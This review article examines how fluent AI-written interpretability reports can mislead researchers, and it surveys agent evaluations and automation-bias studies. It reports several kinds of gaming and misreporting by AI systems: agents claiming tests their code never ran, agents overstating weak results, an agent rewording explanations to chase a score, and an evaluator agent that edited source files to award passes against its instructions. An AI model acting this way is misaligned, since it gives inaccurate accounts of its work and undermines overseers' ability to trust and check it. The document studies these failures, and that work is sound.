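# Researcher overreliance on fluent AI-written interpretability reports

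## What an AI-written interpretability report is and how overreliance is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its behaviour by examining the computations inside it. The developers of a large language model choose how it learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to work out by slow experiment how it adds two numbers or completes a sentence. Some researchers now give part of this work to research agents, which are language models that plan and run experiments with software tools and then write a report on the results. These reports can be well written but wrong. Overreliance occurs when a researcher accepts a wrong finding because they trusted the report more than it deserved.

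### A mechanism claim and how researchers test it

Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a transformer as a shared stream of information that successive layers read from and write to. Attention heads move information between words of the input, and MLP blocks, the other main components, transform the information at each word separately. A circuit is a set of these components that carry out a task together. A mechanism claim is a claim that a particular part of the network does a particular job in producing a behaviour.

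The standard example is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, continues with "Mary". In the published analysis, some attention heads detect that John occurs twice, others steer later heads away from John, and a last group, the "name movers", copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. One name mover is head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero). The statement "Head 9.9 copies the name Mary to the final position" is a mechanism claim. These heads form what is probably the best-studied circuit in any language model, but papers differ on its size. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 26 heads, while *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses 18.

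To test the claim, a researcher can ablate the head (remove its output, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value) and check whether "Mary" becomes a less likely continuation. Activation patching is a finer version of this test. The researcher runs the model on a second sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is John, saves the output of head 9.9, and pastes it into the run on the original sentence. If the model then shifts towards John, the head was carrying the name. Barez and colleagues define the effect as M(normal run) − M(patched run), where M is some score of the output, such as how strongly the model favours "Mary" over "John". If that margin is 4 in the normal run and 1 after patching, the effect is 3, and most of the preference for Mary passed through that head.

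A whole circuit has to be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it explains. It is necessary if the behaviour degrades without it, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it runs on another input's values. According to Barez and colleagues, small circuits rarely meet both conditions, and a circuit usually explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. Even a good claim about a mechanism therefore tends to be partial, and a confident sentence about "the" mechanism omits this.

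An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model produced a single output. Software replaces the model's MLP blocks with an approximate copy made of features, which are internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. It then draws an arrow wherever one feature influenced another on the way to the output. For the sentence above, the arrows might run from features for the two names to the word "Mary". Because the copy is approximate, the graph may cover only part of the mechanism. The full graph is also usually too large to read, so someone has to prune it and group its nodes first.

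### What a research agent hands over

The most detailed agent-written reports look like short scientific papers, with a hypothesis, a methods section, numbers, diagrams and a conclusion. Others contain much less. Haklay and colleagues gave 20 example sentences and the list of components in a known circuit to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In each round the agent read the latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Its final output was a concise description of what the component does and a brief summary of the key evidence. Hypotheses the agent dropped along the way appear in such a summary only if the agent includes them.

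The agent that Khan and colleagues built works in a similar loop of observation, hypothesis and causal test. It gives each component one of five role labels, adds a short note on what the component does, and describes the whole circuit's task. One of their test networks computes the running fraction of the letter x in a sequence. The correct labels are "indicator" for an MLP block in the first layer and "aggregator" for a head in the second. Roughly, the MLP block flags each x and the head pools the flags.

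In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) ask for a standard package containing the agent's plan, report, code and data, plus a walkthrough of the code. They want the plan because comparing it with the code can show that the agent quietly replaced the intended method with one that gave a nicer result. Code, data, logs and intermediate results are the report's artifacts, and a reader may receive all of them or none.

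Agreeing with a report means accepting three claims: that the agent ran the experiment, that the number in the report is the one the experiment produced, and that this number supports the mechanism. In practice, one claim can hold without the others, and this happens in human work as well. Bai and colleagues found a human-written repository with no code for some of the experiments in the accompanying paper, so an outsider could not confirm how, or whether, anyone had run them. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66 where a rerun gave 0.72, because the agent had used only the first 20 examples and did not mention it. On the Mary-and-John task, an agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, even though its circuit had kept −4.2 per cent of the full model's performance when run as a check. A circuit that performs the task should keep close to 100 per cent. In that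 case the agent had run the experiment and the figure was visible, but the figure did not support the mechanism.

That last step can be unreliable even when everyone has worked competently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small and the same name task under 15,840 combinations of settings, with every setting taken from a published implementation. Only 7,561 runs produced a claim. A fixed rule turned each resulting circuit into a standard statement about how the model works, and the statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs of these runs. The most common statement covered only 41.1 per cent of the runs that produced a claim. These figures must depend in part on how finely the rule separates one statement from another, and the study covers one small model and one task. Still, a reader who reruns an agent's code and gets the same number has confirmed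 the number, but doesn't know whether other defensible settings would have led to a different claim.

### Measuring overreliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour. Trust is a state of mind that may or may not lead to that behaviour, and a researcher short of time can accept a report without much trusting it. The opposite failure is underreliance, the rejection of output that was right. A measure of how often people agree with an AI system doesn't distinguish these failures from appropriate reliance, so experimenters need to know which claims are wrong and count acceptances of wrong claims separately from rejections of correct ones.

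Two rates do most of the work. The false-acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong claims that a reviewer accepts, and the correct-acceptance rate, t, is the share of right claims that the same reviewer accepts. False trust looks at the matter from the other end: it is the share of accepted claims that are in fact wrong. If p is the share of wrong claims in the whole pile of N, the reviewer accepts pfN wrong claims and (1 − p)tN right ones. N cancels, which leaves

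false trust = pf / (pf + (1 − p)t)

Suppose 20 of 200 mechanism claims, or 10 per cent, are wrong. A reviewer who reads a plain report accepts 90 per cent of the right claims and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. With a smoother report of the same content, these rates rise to 95 and 80 per cent.

| Invented example | Plain report | Smoother report |
|---|---|---|
| Right claims accepted (of 180) | 162 | 171 |
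| Wrong claims accepted (of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| All claims accepted | 174 | 187 |
| False trust | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| Correct verdicts (of 200) | 170 | 175 |

Wrong acceptances rise by a third and the number of errors the reviewer catches falls by half, from eight to four, but false trust barely changes because right claims far outnumber wrong ones. A reviewer who could not tell right from wrong, and so accepted both kinds of claim at the same rate, would reach a ceiling where false trust equals p, here 10 per cent. The small rise covers about half the distance between the first reviewer and that ceiling. Overall accuracy, in the last row, nevertheless improves, because with the smoother report the reviewer also accepts nine right claims that they would otherwise have rejected. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. When Khan and colleagues score explanations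 with two judges, they keep the lower score, on the ground that crediting a wrong mechanism does more harm than undervaluing an incomplete one.

Real data can show the same divergence. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to hard entrance-exam problems. Half of the answers were deliberately wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60.4 per cent of the right ones and 54.2 per cent of the wrong ones. With an added explanation arguing for the answer, the rates were 74.0 and 58.0 per cent. Acceptance of wrong answers rose, but false trust fell from 47.3 to 43.9 per cent, as the formula gives for p = 0.5. The rise in false acceptance is weak evidence by itself, because with 25 people per condition and four wrong answers each, it amounts to about four extra acceptances.

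False trust also depends on the share of claims that are wrong, so it cannot be compared directly across settings. If people still accept 74.0 per cent of correct claims and 58.0 per cent of wrong ones, but only a tenth of the claims are wrong, false trust drops from 43.9 to 8.0 per cent even though nobody has become more careful. The two acceptance rates are better for comparing studies, but they may shift too, since automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, can grow when errors are rare.

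These measurements require knowing which claims are wrong, and for natural networks that is often unclear. Haklay and colleagues checked a head that an earlier paper had labelled a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before. It gave that word its highest attention in only 42 per cent of 150 text samples, which leaves it unclear whether the label is wrong. To avoid this problem, Khan and colleagues use 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the correct explanation of each component is known. For fluent text, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend inserting errors on purpose and counting how many of them readers find.

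A high false-acceptance rate does not prove overreliance, because a careful reader can check a claim properly and still be mistaken. In simpler tasks, researchers ask for a person's own answer first and see how often the AI's advice changes it. That is hard to do with a forty-claim report on a network whose internals the reader has never seen. An experimenter can instead hold the claims fixed, vary one thing about the report, and see whether the false-acceptance rate changes.

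### How direct the evidence is

No one seems to have tested experimentally whether the fluency of an interpretability report affects how specialists judge its claims. Such an experiment would ask specialists to judge one set of mechanism claims, some known to be wrong, written up in two versions that differ only in fluency. Searches of arXiv for papers since 2025 found no such study, but they did not cover blogs and forums, where some interpretability work first appears.

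*Style over Substance?* (2026) has the nearest design. It varies the writing style of scientific papers under an instruction to preserve all claims, evidence and terminology, but its reviewers are language models. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) uses human raters, who tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had improved, most of all for clarity and excitement, though they often preferred the human original. These preferences do not show which texts the raters believed more. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), an observational study of manuscripts, found that complex language in machine-assisted papers often accompanied weak science. Polish has therefore become a poorer guide to quality, but the data do not show how far any reader was misled. Within interpretability, Barez and colleagues warn that current evaluation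 practice rewards explanations that are "persuasive rather than faithful", though this is an informed complaint rather than a measurement.

The evidence that researchers rely too much on AI-written interpretability reports is indirect and comes from three kinds of studies. Tests of interpretability agents measure how often and in what ways their reports are wrong, but seldom whether a human reader would notice. Experiments on automation bias and AI-written explanations measure what people accept, but mostly with non-specialists and on questions far simpler than how a circuit works. Studies of reviewers judging machine-written papers involve the most similar readers and documents, but the papers they compare usually differ in much more than their prose.

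## How wrong mechanism claims end up in well-written reports

In early 2026, Bai and colleagues carried out what is probably the broadest check of interpretability reports against the code and data behind them. They assembled 30 research outputs, each a report with its artifacts. An agent produced ten of them by replicating published findings, such as the Mary-and-John circuit, with the goal, the hypothesis and some suggested methods in its instructions. The same agent produced ten more by working on open-ended questions with no established answer, such as how a model represents sarcasm or why it struggles to write an exact number of items. The last ten were the code repositories of human-written research papers.

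### Checking 30 research outputs

The team then built MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator that runs on Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and answers yes-or-no questions about each output. The questions are of three kinds:

- **Coherence:** whether the conclusions match the recorded results, the code follows the plan, the effects are large enough to matter, the choices have a justification, and the main results come with error bars or a similar measure of uncertainty.
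- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs and computes the right thing, and whether a fresh session of the model gets the same results to within 5 per cent. This session sees the plan and the code but not the report, because it could otherwise copy the conclusions.
- **Generalisability:** whether the finding holds for another model or for new inputs, and whether a new method works on a similar task.

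MechEvalAgent examined each output three times, and an item passed only if it passed every time.

| What MechEvalAgent looked for | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Outputs with at least one reproducibility failure | over 90% |
| Outputs with at least one coherence failure | 80% |
| Sound code (average of four items) | 60% |
| A measure of uncertainty for the main results | 80% |
| Code that follows the plan | 23.3% |
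| A justification for choices and conclusions | 23.3% |
| Effects large enough to matter | 6.7% |

These rates overstate how many findings were wrong. A block of code that crashed counts as a failure even if the agent fixed it a few lines later, as it often did. A block that repeats an earlier one also counts as a failure. A result without error bars is poorly supported, but it may still be true.

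The five consistency items failed 27.3 per cent of the time on average. That average and the table's rates for four of the items imply that the fifth, whether the conclusions match the recorded results, failed in only about one of the 30 outputs. Reports almost never flatly contradicted their own numbers, so a reader who compared the conclusion with the results section would have found few problems. Most of the problems were in how the code had produced the numbers and in what the numbers could support.

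Human-written repositories had these problems too. They passed 78.9 per cent of checks, against 75.0 per cent for the agent's replications and 75.7 per cent for its open-ended work. The clearest difference was in statistics: all 20 agent-written outputs lacked a measure of uncertainty, as did four of the ten human-written ones. However, every generalisability failure was in a human-written repository, partly because those often contain code for one particular kind of model.

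### Tests that the code never ran

A reader who sees that an agent "validated" a circuit will assume that it intervened on the model and watched the behaviour change. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the same project, described a case where this assumption fails. On a task like the Mary-and-John one, the agent's validation code only checked whether a component was in the list of source nodes, presumably the ones the agent could choose from, and ran no experiment on the model. Any component on the list passes such a check, including one that does nothing for the task. The word "validated" in the write-up would then correctly report that the component passed the check, but would give almost no evidence that it belongs in the circuit.

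Tan also described agents that claimed ablation studies with no sign of them in the code, and agents that claimed causal validation when they had only made non-causal checks. He gave no counts, but the June 2026 benchmark by Khan and colleagues includes counts for a similar failure. They ran Claude Code on 31 of their small networks, without the fixed loop that their own agent has to follow. It made a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

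Claude Code and the structured agent did equally well at describing what each network does, both getting 76.7 per cent right. A network's task can sometimes be guessed from examples. For the network that computes the running fraction of the letter x, the examples include the input c, x, a with the output 0, 1/2, 1/3, and most people could guess the task from that. What each component contributes is harder to guess, and Claude Code scored lower there. A report could therefore describe the network's behaviour correctly and then assign roles to components that nobody had tested.

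Even the roles assigned to components are often right without a test. When the researchers removed the validation stage from their own agent, the share of components with the correct role label fell by only four to seven percentage points for three of the four language models, and rose by one point for the fourth. Descriptions of whole tasks got worse by more, up to 14 points. So untested claims in this setting are usually right, which makes it harder for readers to learn from experience that the tests were missing.

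### Numbers that cover less than the text implies

An agent can also report a number from a real experiment without saying which examples it covers. This happened in the replication where the correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.72 once a rerun went beyond the first 20 examples. The agent was looking for the components GPT-2 uses to predict acronyms, such as "CEO" from "Chief Executive Officer", and it used the correlation to evaluate its circuit. MechEvalAgent followed the plan, used the whole dataset, and found the discrepancy in all three of its runs. The human judge recorded no problem with this result.

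The circuit scored better on the full dataset than on the first 20 examples, so the agent had not picked the subset to make its result look better. The omission still matters, because a reader would give less weight to a correlation from 20 examples than to one from the whole set. Rerunning the agent's code would not have exposed the omission, since it would presumably have returned 0.66 again. The discrepancy showed up because a second session reimplemented the experiment from the plan.

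A human judge caught a similar error that MechEvalAgent missed. In an open-ended project on how models handle instructions in several languages, the research agent reported a support value of +0.13 for a neuron it had identified. It presented this value as the average for the full task, but the value came only from a translation task. Catching the error requires some understanding of what the number should represent, because the code can run without problems even when the number is mislabeled.

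### Conclusions that go beyond the result

The verdict on the Mary-and-John circuit was "strongly supports", but the circuit scored −4.2 per cent. The score is the circuit's preference for the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the full model's preference, so the circuit alone very slightly favoured the wrong name, "John". MechEvalAgent's evaluation noted that the agent had carried out all five steps of its plan, that its attention thresholds were arbitrary, and that the verdict contradicted the result. The human judge also failed this item, but wrote only that the justification was insufficient.

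In an open-ended project, an agent investigated how models recognise questions that the given text does not answer. It proposed a circuit and compared the effect of ablating it with the effect of ablating randomly chosen components. Ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect, whereas the ratio should be well above one if a circuit is important for the task. The agent still claimed that the circuit was important, even though its well-chosen control had contradicted this.

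Given this ratio, the ablation doesn't provide the support it was meant to. The ratio doesn't prove that the circuit is irrelevant, because random components can include ones that the model needs for nearly everything, and removing those badly damages performance on any task. The human judge again wrote only that the justification was insufficient. Both judges found the right weak spot, but a researcher who received that comment would not know that the central experiment had failed.

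Other overstatements are smaller and appear in sentences that are mostly true. One agent in the benchmark by Khan and colleagues correctly described the attention head in the running-fraction network as computing the fraction from earlier positions, but added that it attends more to positions with an x. The head attends evenly to all earlier positions. For the input c, x, a, the MLP block flags the positions as 0, 1, 0, and an even average gives the correct answer of 1/3. Extra weight on the x would make the answer too high, so the mechanism the agent described would not compute the fraction.

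A validation plan for this head had the agent replace the head's output with its average and measure whether the network's output still tracked the fraction. That would show whether the network needs the head, but not how the head divides its attention, so the test could not distinguish the true version of the sentence from the false one. The human raters gave the plan one point out of two.

Haklay and colleagues' agent mixed experimental results with speculation when it described head 9.9 in GPT-2 small. It presented the head as a specialised "human recipient identification" mechanism, and reported an attention weight of 0.7 to 0.95 on the person who is not acting and a drop of 0.08 to 0.16 in the probability of the right name after ablation. Those figures summarise its experiments, although "ablation" is presumably a loose word for patching, since its toolkit had no separate ablation function.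 The agent then wrote that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense" because human social interactions are reciprocal, which no experiment on GPT-2 could test.

A third statement in the same text is harder to judge. The agent wrote that the head encodes position and structure, not the identity of a name, because patching did not transfer specific names. This is hard to reconcile with the published account, in which the head copies the name itself. If that account is right, patching in the head's output from a sentence about other people should make their names more likely. The agent may have run the wrong patch, or it may have found something real. All three statements sound equally confident, so to judge them the reader has to know which experiments could have produced each one.

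Agents also mistake correlation for cause. The logit lens is a technique that reads a component's intermediate output as if it were the model's final prediction. A component whose output resembles the answer can look important through the logit lens even if removing it makes no difference. Khan and colleagues deliberately included such components when they moved from small networks to a real model, studying a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Meta's Llama-3-8B. Three people rated each explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight components right and two partly right. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one right, two partly right and seven wrong, mostly because it treated signals from the logit lens or from position as causes. Gemini had given the best explanations on the small networks, so this result, though from only one circuit, is a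 reason not to assume that an agent's record on constructed networks will carry over to a real model.

### Forming hypotheses and testing them

The benchmark also shows where the agent's errors arise. Khan and colleagues scored each stage of the loop separately for the four language models, on networks with 163 components in total.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
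|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis follows from the observation (0–2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Planned test would really test it (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code runs without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Correct role label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role description (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |

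The three stronger models nearly always formed a hypothesis that fit what they observed. They were less good at designing an experiment that could refute it, and GPT-5.4, which designed the best experiments, failed to run its code almost half the time. The first two rows are based on only 17 components. One author rated the first row, and the two raters for the second agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction matches what Bai and colleagues found in longer reports.

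A hypothesis that fits the observations makes a report plausible, and readers can see that fit much more easily than they can see the quality of the test. The benchmark's agent has up to five attempts at running code in each stage and up to three rounds of hypothesis and test for each component. If it still has no supported hypothesis, it keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation and moves on. The required output for each component has fields for the role label and its description but none for whether the test succeeded, so a hypothesis that failed three times appears in the same form as one that passed, even if the agent writes nothing dishonest.

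The way people score explanations can also contribute to this problem. Parkhamchuk and Payne studied explanations of single features, a simpler task than explaining a circuit. They found that 19 of 50 explanations from Delphi, a widely used automatic tool, failed at least one of their criteria. Two were factually wrong, and most of the others were too broad or too narrow, or missed that the feature was about the model's next word. They then built an agent that could test its explanations, but it scored about the same as Delphi, averaging 81.6 per cent across 27 features against Delphi's 83.8 per cent.

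An explanation's score measures how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active. In one run the agent tested four theories, then rephrased its explanation 45 times to try to gain two points, without investigating further. In several runs it reached a correct explanation and then revised it into a worse one. Human experts who had investigated the same features scored only 67.6 per cent. For one feature, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent on one of the tests, while a human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59 per cent.

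Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the human explanations were better and that the scorer penalised them for including qualifications. They set the criteria for a good explanation themselves, so this is partly their own judgement, and a long explanation may be harder to use. But if they are right, an agent that optimises such a score will learn to leave out exceptions, which will also make its explanations easier to read.

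### Memorised findings presented as discoveries

An agent can also reach a correct conclusion without relying much on its experiments. Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The circuits ranged from eight attention heads for acronyms in GPT-2 small to 64 heads in LLaMA-7B that track which object is in which box. A second language model, GPT-5, tried to match each of the agent's explanations to a published one. By this measure the agent was competitive with the experts, although it seldom matched them fully.

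The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.1, the agent's underlying model, what it knew about the Mary-and-John circuit, without letting it run experiments. It named the published groups of heads, explained what each group does, and gave the layer and number of most heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the published account. Claude had never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. Most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and some were wrong, so the write-ups contained no clear sign of recall. A reader would have seen a series of hypotheses and experiments that ended in the right answer.

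The agent did not rely on memory alone. The researchers mixed the experimental results with increasing proportions of randomly shuffled ones before the agent saw them, which would have made no difference if it had used only memory. Its accuracy fell sharply, but only once shuffled values made up more than about 70 per cent of the mixture. Below that, either the agent used memory to make up for the corrupted data or the real pattern was still visible through the noise, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

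Some circuits are also easy to guess. Claude did not recognise the paper on tracking objects in boxes, yet it could outline a mechanism similar to the published one from a single example sentence. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass, also did about as well as the agent. Unlike the simpler system, the agent could invent new sentences to test, for example, whether a head responds to companies as well as people, but its final explanations weren't measurably better. A long record of experiments in a report is therefore weak evidence that the conclusion depended on them.

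This matters most when researchers decide how far to trust an agent on a circuit that nobody has explained. Memory can't help the agent there, so it may do worse than its record on published circuits suggests. Bai and colleagues suspect that memory was also behind the "strongly supports" verdict, since the hypothesis was a published result that the agent had probably seen in training, but they did not test this. Khan and colleagues avoided most of the problem by using constructed networks, and they left out the two that perform the Mary-and-John task.

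Published explanations are not a reliable standard for checking a report either. The agent's experiments did not consistently show the published pattern for the previous-token head, which led to the finding that the head fits its label in 42 per cent of cases. Haklay and colleagues found a similar problem in the boxes circuit, where 40 heads share the label "value fetcher", meaning that they retrieve the object from the right box. In 500 examples, 28 of the 40 gave the correct object their highest attention less than half the time. For one head, the logit lens showed a wrong object as the top prediction in 66 per cent of cases. The label may still be a fair summary of the group, since a head can contribute to a task without doing it every time. But a reviewer who checked the agent's description of one of these heads against the original paper could easily have rejected it even if it was more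 accurate than the published one.

The same researchers proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's behaviour, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' grouping for the Mary-and-John circuit scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. In all five tasks where they ran the test, the agent's average fell between random grouping and the experts' version. Its written explanations had looked closer to the experts' work than its groupings turned out to be. The test only measures whether heads belong together, so it doesn't detect a wrong description of a sensible group.

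### What human judges caught and missed

In the study by Bai and colleagues, three authors served as human judges, using the same checklists as MechEvalAgent. They had all the artifacts and reran the code. They spent 2.2 hours per output on average: one hour on a replication, 2.3 on an open-ended project and 3.35 on a human-written repository. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than half an hour for an agent's output and about an hour for a human-written repository.

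The judges found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 more. If all of them are real, the judges found 87 of 138, or 63 per cent, with the code in front of them and a list of what to look for. This figure measures how many failed checklist items the judges caught, not how often someone accepted a wrong mechanism claim. The missed failures are also hard to blame on good writing. MechEvalAgent alone found more than half of the issues in reproducibility and generalisability, but only 22.6 per cent of those in coherence. The judges did best at comparing text with evidence and worst where they had to run things, which suggests that lack of time was a bigger problem than misleading prose.

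There are also reasons to doubt the figure of 51. Only one judge examined each output, so nobody knows how many of the extra issues a second person would have found. The paper's appendix says MechEvalAgent found 4.57 issues per project that people missed, or about 137 in all. That is close to 138, the total number of issues that people or MechEvalAgent found, so the appendix figure may measure something else. The judges rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, which supports the extra findings, but they were rating their own tool after reading its detailed explanations. A specific, well-argued explanation from an AI system might persuade them of a doubtful issue as easily as of a real one.

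MechEvalAgent and the judges agreed on more than 80 per cent of items overall, but some of their disagreement was about the checklist itself. When an agent copied a block of code to run it on new inputs, MechEvalAgent called the copy redundant and the judges usually didn't, so they agreed on that item only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The judges also raised at least one false alarm. In a project on how models represent uncertainty, the judge criticised the agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without giving a reason, but the code switched only if the first model failed to load.

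The researchers also ran two restricted versions of MechEvalAgent. One read only the final report, and the other saw all the files but could not run the code. Their agreement with the human judges fell to about 45 per cent on average, and both failed outputs too often, which suggests that seeing only the prose does not always make an evaluator too trusting. The checklist probably explains part of this, because it includes whether the results can be reproduced, and an evaluator that cannot run anything has little basis for a pass. A researcher reading a report for its findings has no such checklist and does not have to fail what they cannot confirm.

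When a case was unclear, the full version of MechEvalAgent tended to use ambiguities in the checklist to award a pass. In some early runs it edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter prompts nearly stopped the behaviour.

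## Why people check less when a system is usually right

The human judges in Bai and colleagues' study spent over two hours on each research output, and few researchers can give that much time to a report they only want to use. Someone who receives several reports a week has to choose which claims to check, and the obvious guide is how often the agent has been right before. Automation bias can develop from this choice. Each correct report makes an error in the next one look less likely, so checking seems less useful but takes just as long. The researcher then turns their attention to other work. When the agent does make a mistake, the report reads like the earlier correct ones, and nothing prompts the researcher to look for the error.

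Psychologists who study how people work with machines distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's output without checking it against other available evidence, or despite evidence that contradicts it. A researcher makes an error of omission if they overlook the agent's failure to run an ablation because the report does not mention it. They make an error of commission if they accept the verdict "strongly supports" for the Mary-and-John circuit when they could see that its score was −4.2 per cent.

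### The flight-simulator experiments

In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka tested for both kinds of error with a simplified cockpit task. In the first study, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map, which happened 100 times over eight sessions of about eight minutes. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

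| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The unaided students almost never missed the six unannounced events, so these were not hard to see. Among the aided students, 23.1 per cent followed all six wrong instructions and only one person followed none, although the evidence against each instruction was on the same screen. The aid still improved performance overall. Students who used it gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. Measuring only overall accuracy would have shown this improvement but hidden the new errors. The aid alone was right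 on 88 of the 100 events, and adding a person to correct it barely improved that total.

On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent, so their errors did not come from thinking too highly of it. The errors were more closely related to a feeling that the aid had taken over the job. Students who agreed more strongly that it let them off-load responsibility had followed more wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. They answered that question after the task, so the feeling may have been a way of explaining their behaviour to themselves. Still, a researcher who says they don't trust research agents may check them no more carefully than one who does.

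### Training, experience and a second person

In her second study, Skitka tried several ways to prevent the errors. Some of the 144 students worked alone and others in pairs, and half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. The training also varied. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and another learned that they had to. A third group learned that they had to check and was also taught about automation bias and both kinds of error.

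Neither the second person nor the word "Verify" made a detectable difference. The second person had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch the instruments, so the pairs were less attentive than two full-time monitors would have been. Learning about the bias reduced errors of commission to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.31 for the students who only had to check and 3.84 for those with the normal training. None of the measures changed errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A likely reason is that a missing instruction, unlike a wrong one, gives people nothing to check and so doesn't remind them of their training.

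Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed two decades of such research in 2010. They used the word "complacency" for monitoring an automated system too little, and found that it occurs mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They concluded that experts and novices both show complacency and automation bias, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with this, because students who had learned about the bias still followed more than 40 per cent of the wrong instructions.

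Experience can reduce the effect without removing it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

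| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This design closely matches the three-step account, because the radiologists saw a good record before they saw any errors. But they all saw the same record, so the experiment cannot show how much the record contributed. The table also compares wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestion. Right suggestions probably helped the radiologists, so the drop overstates how much wrong suggestions hurt them compared with working alone. Even so, very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

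### Doctors who consult a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

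Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). First-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap in reasoning scores on the flawed cases was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was presumably wider among physicians who read the advice.

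The trial shows that a course in critical evaluation did not stop physicians from following bad advice. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a good record, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, and a physician who noticed this had reason to become suspicious. It also had no group without AI advice. A simulation with 223 health professionals, described in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did include a baseline without AI advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (this probably refers to odds). In a 2026 trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, accuracy signals beside the recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points, so some of the harm is probably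 avoidable.

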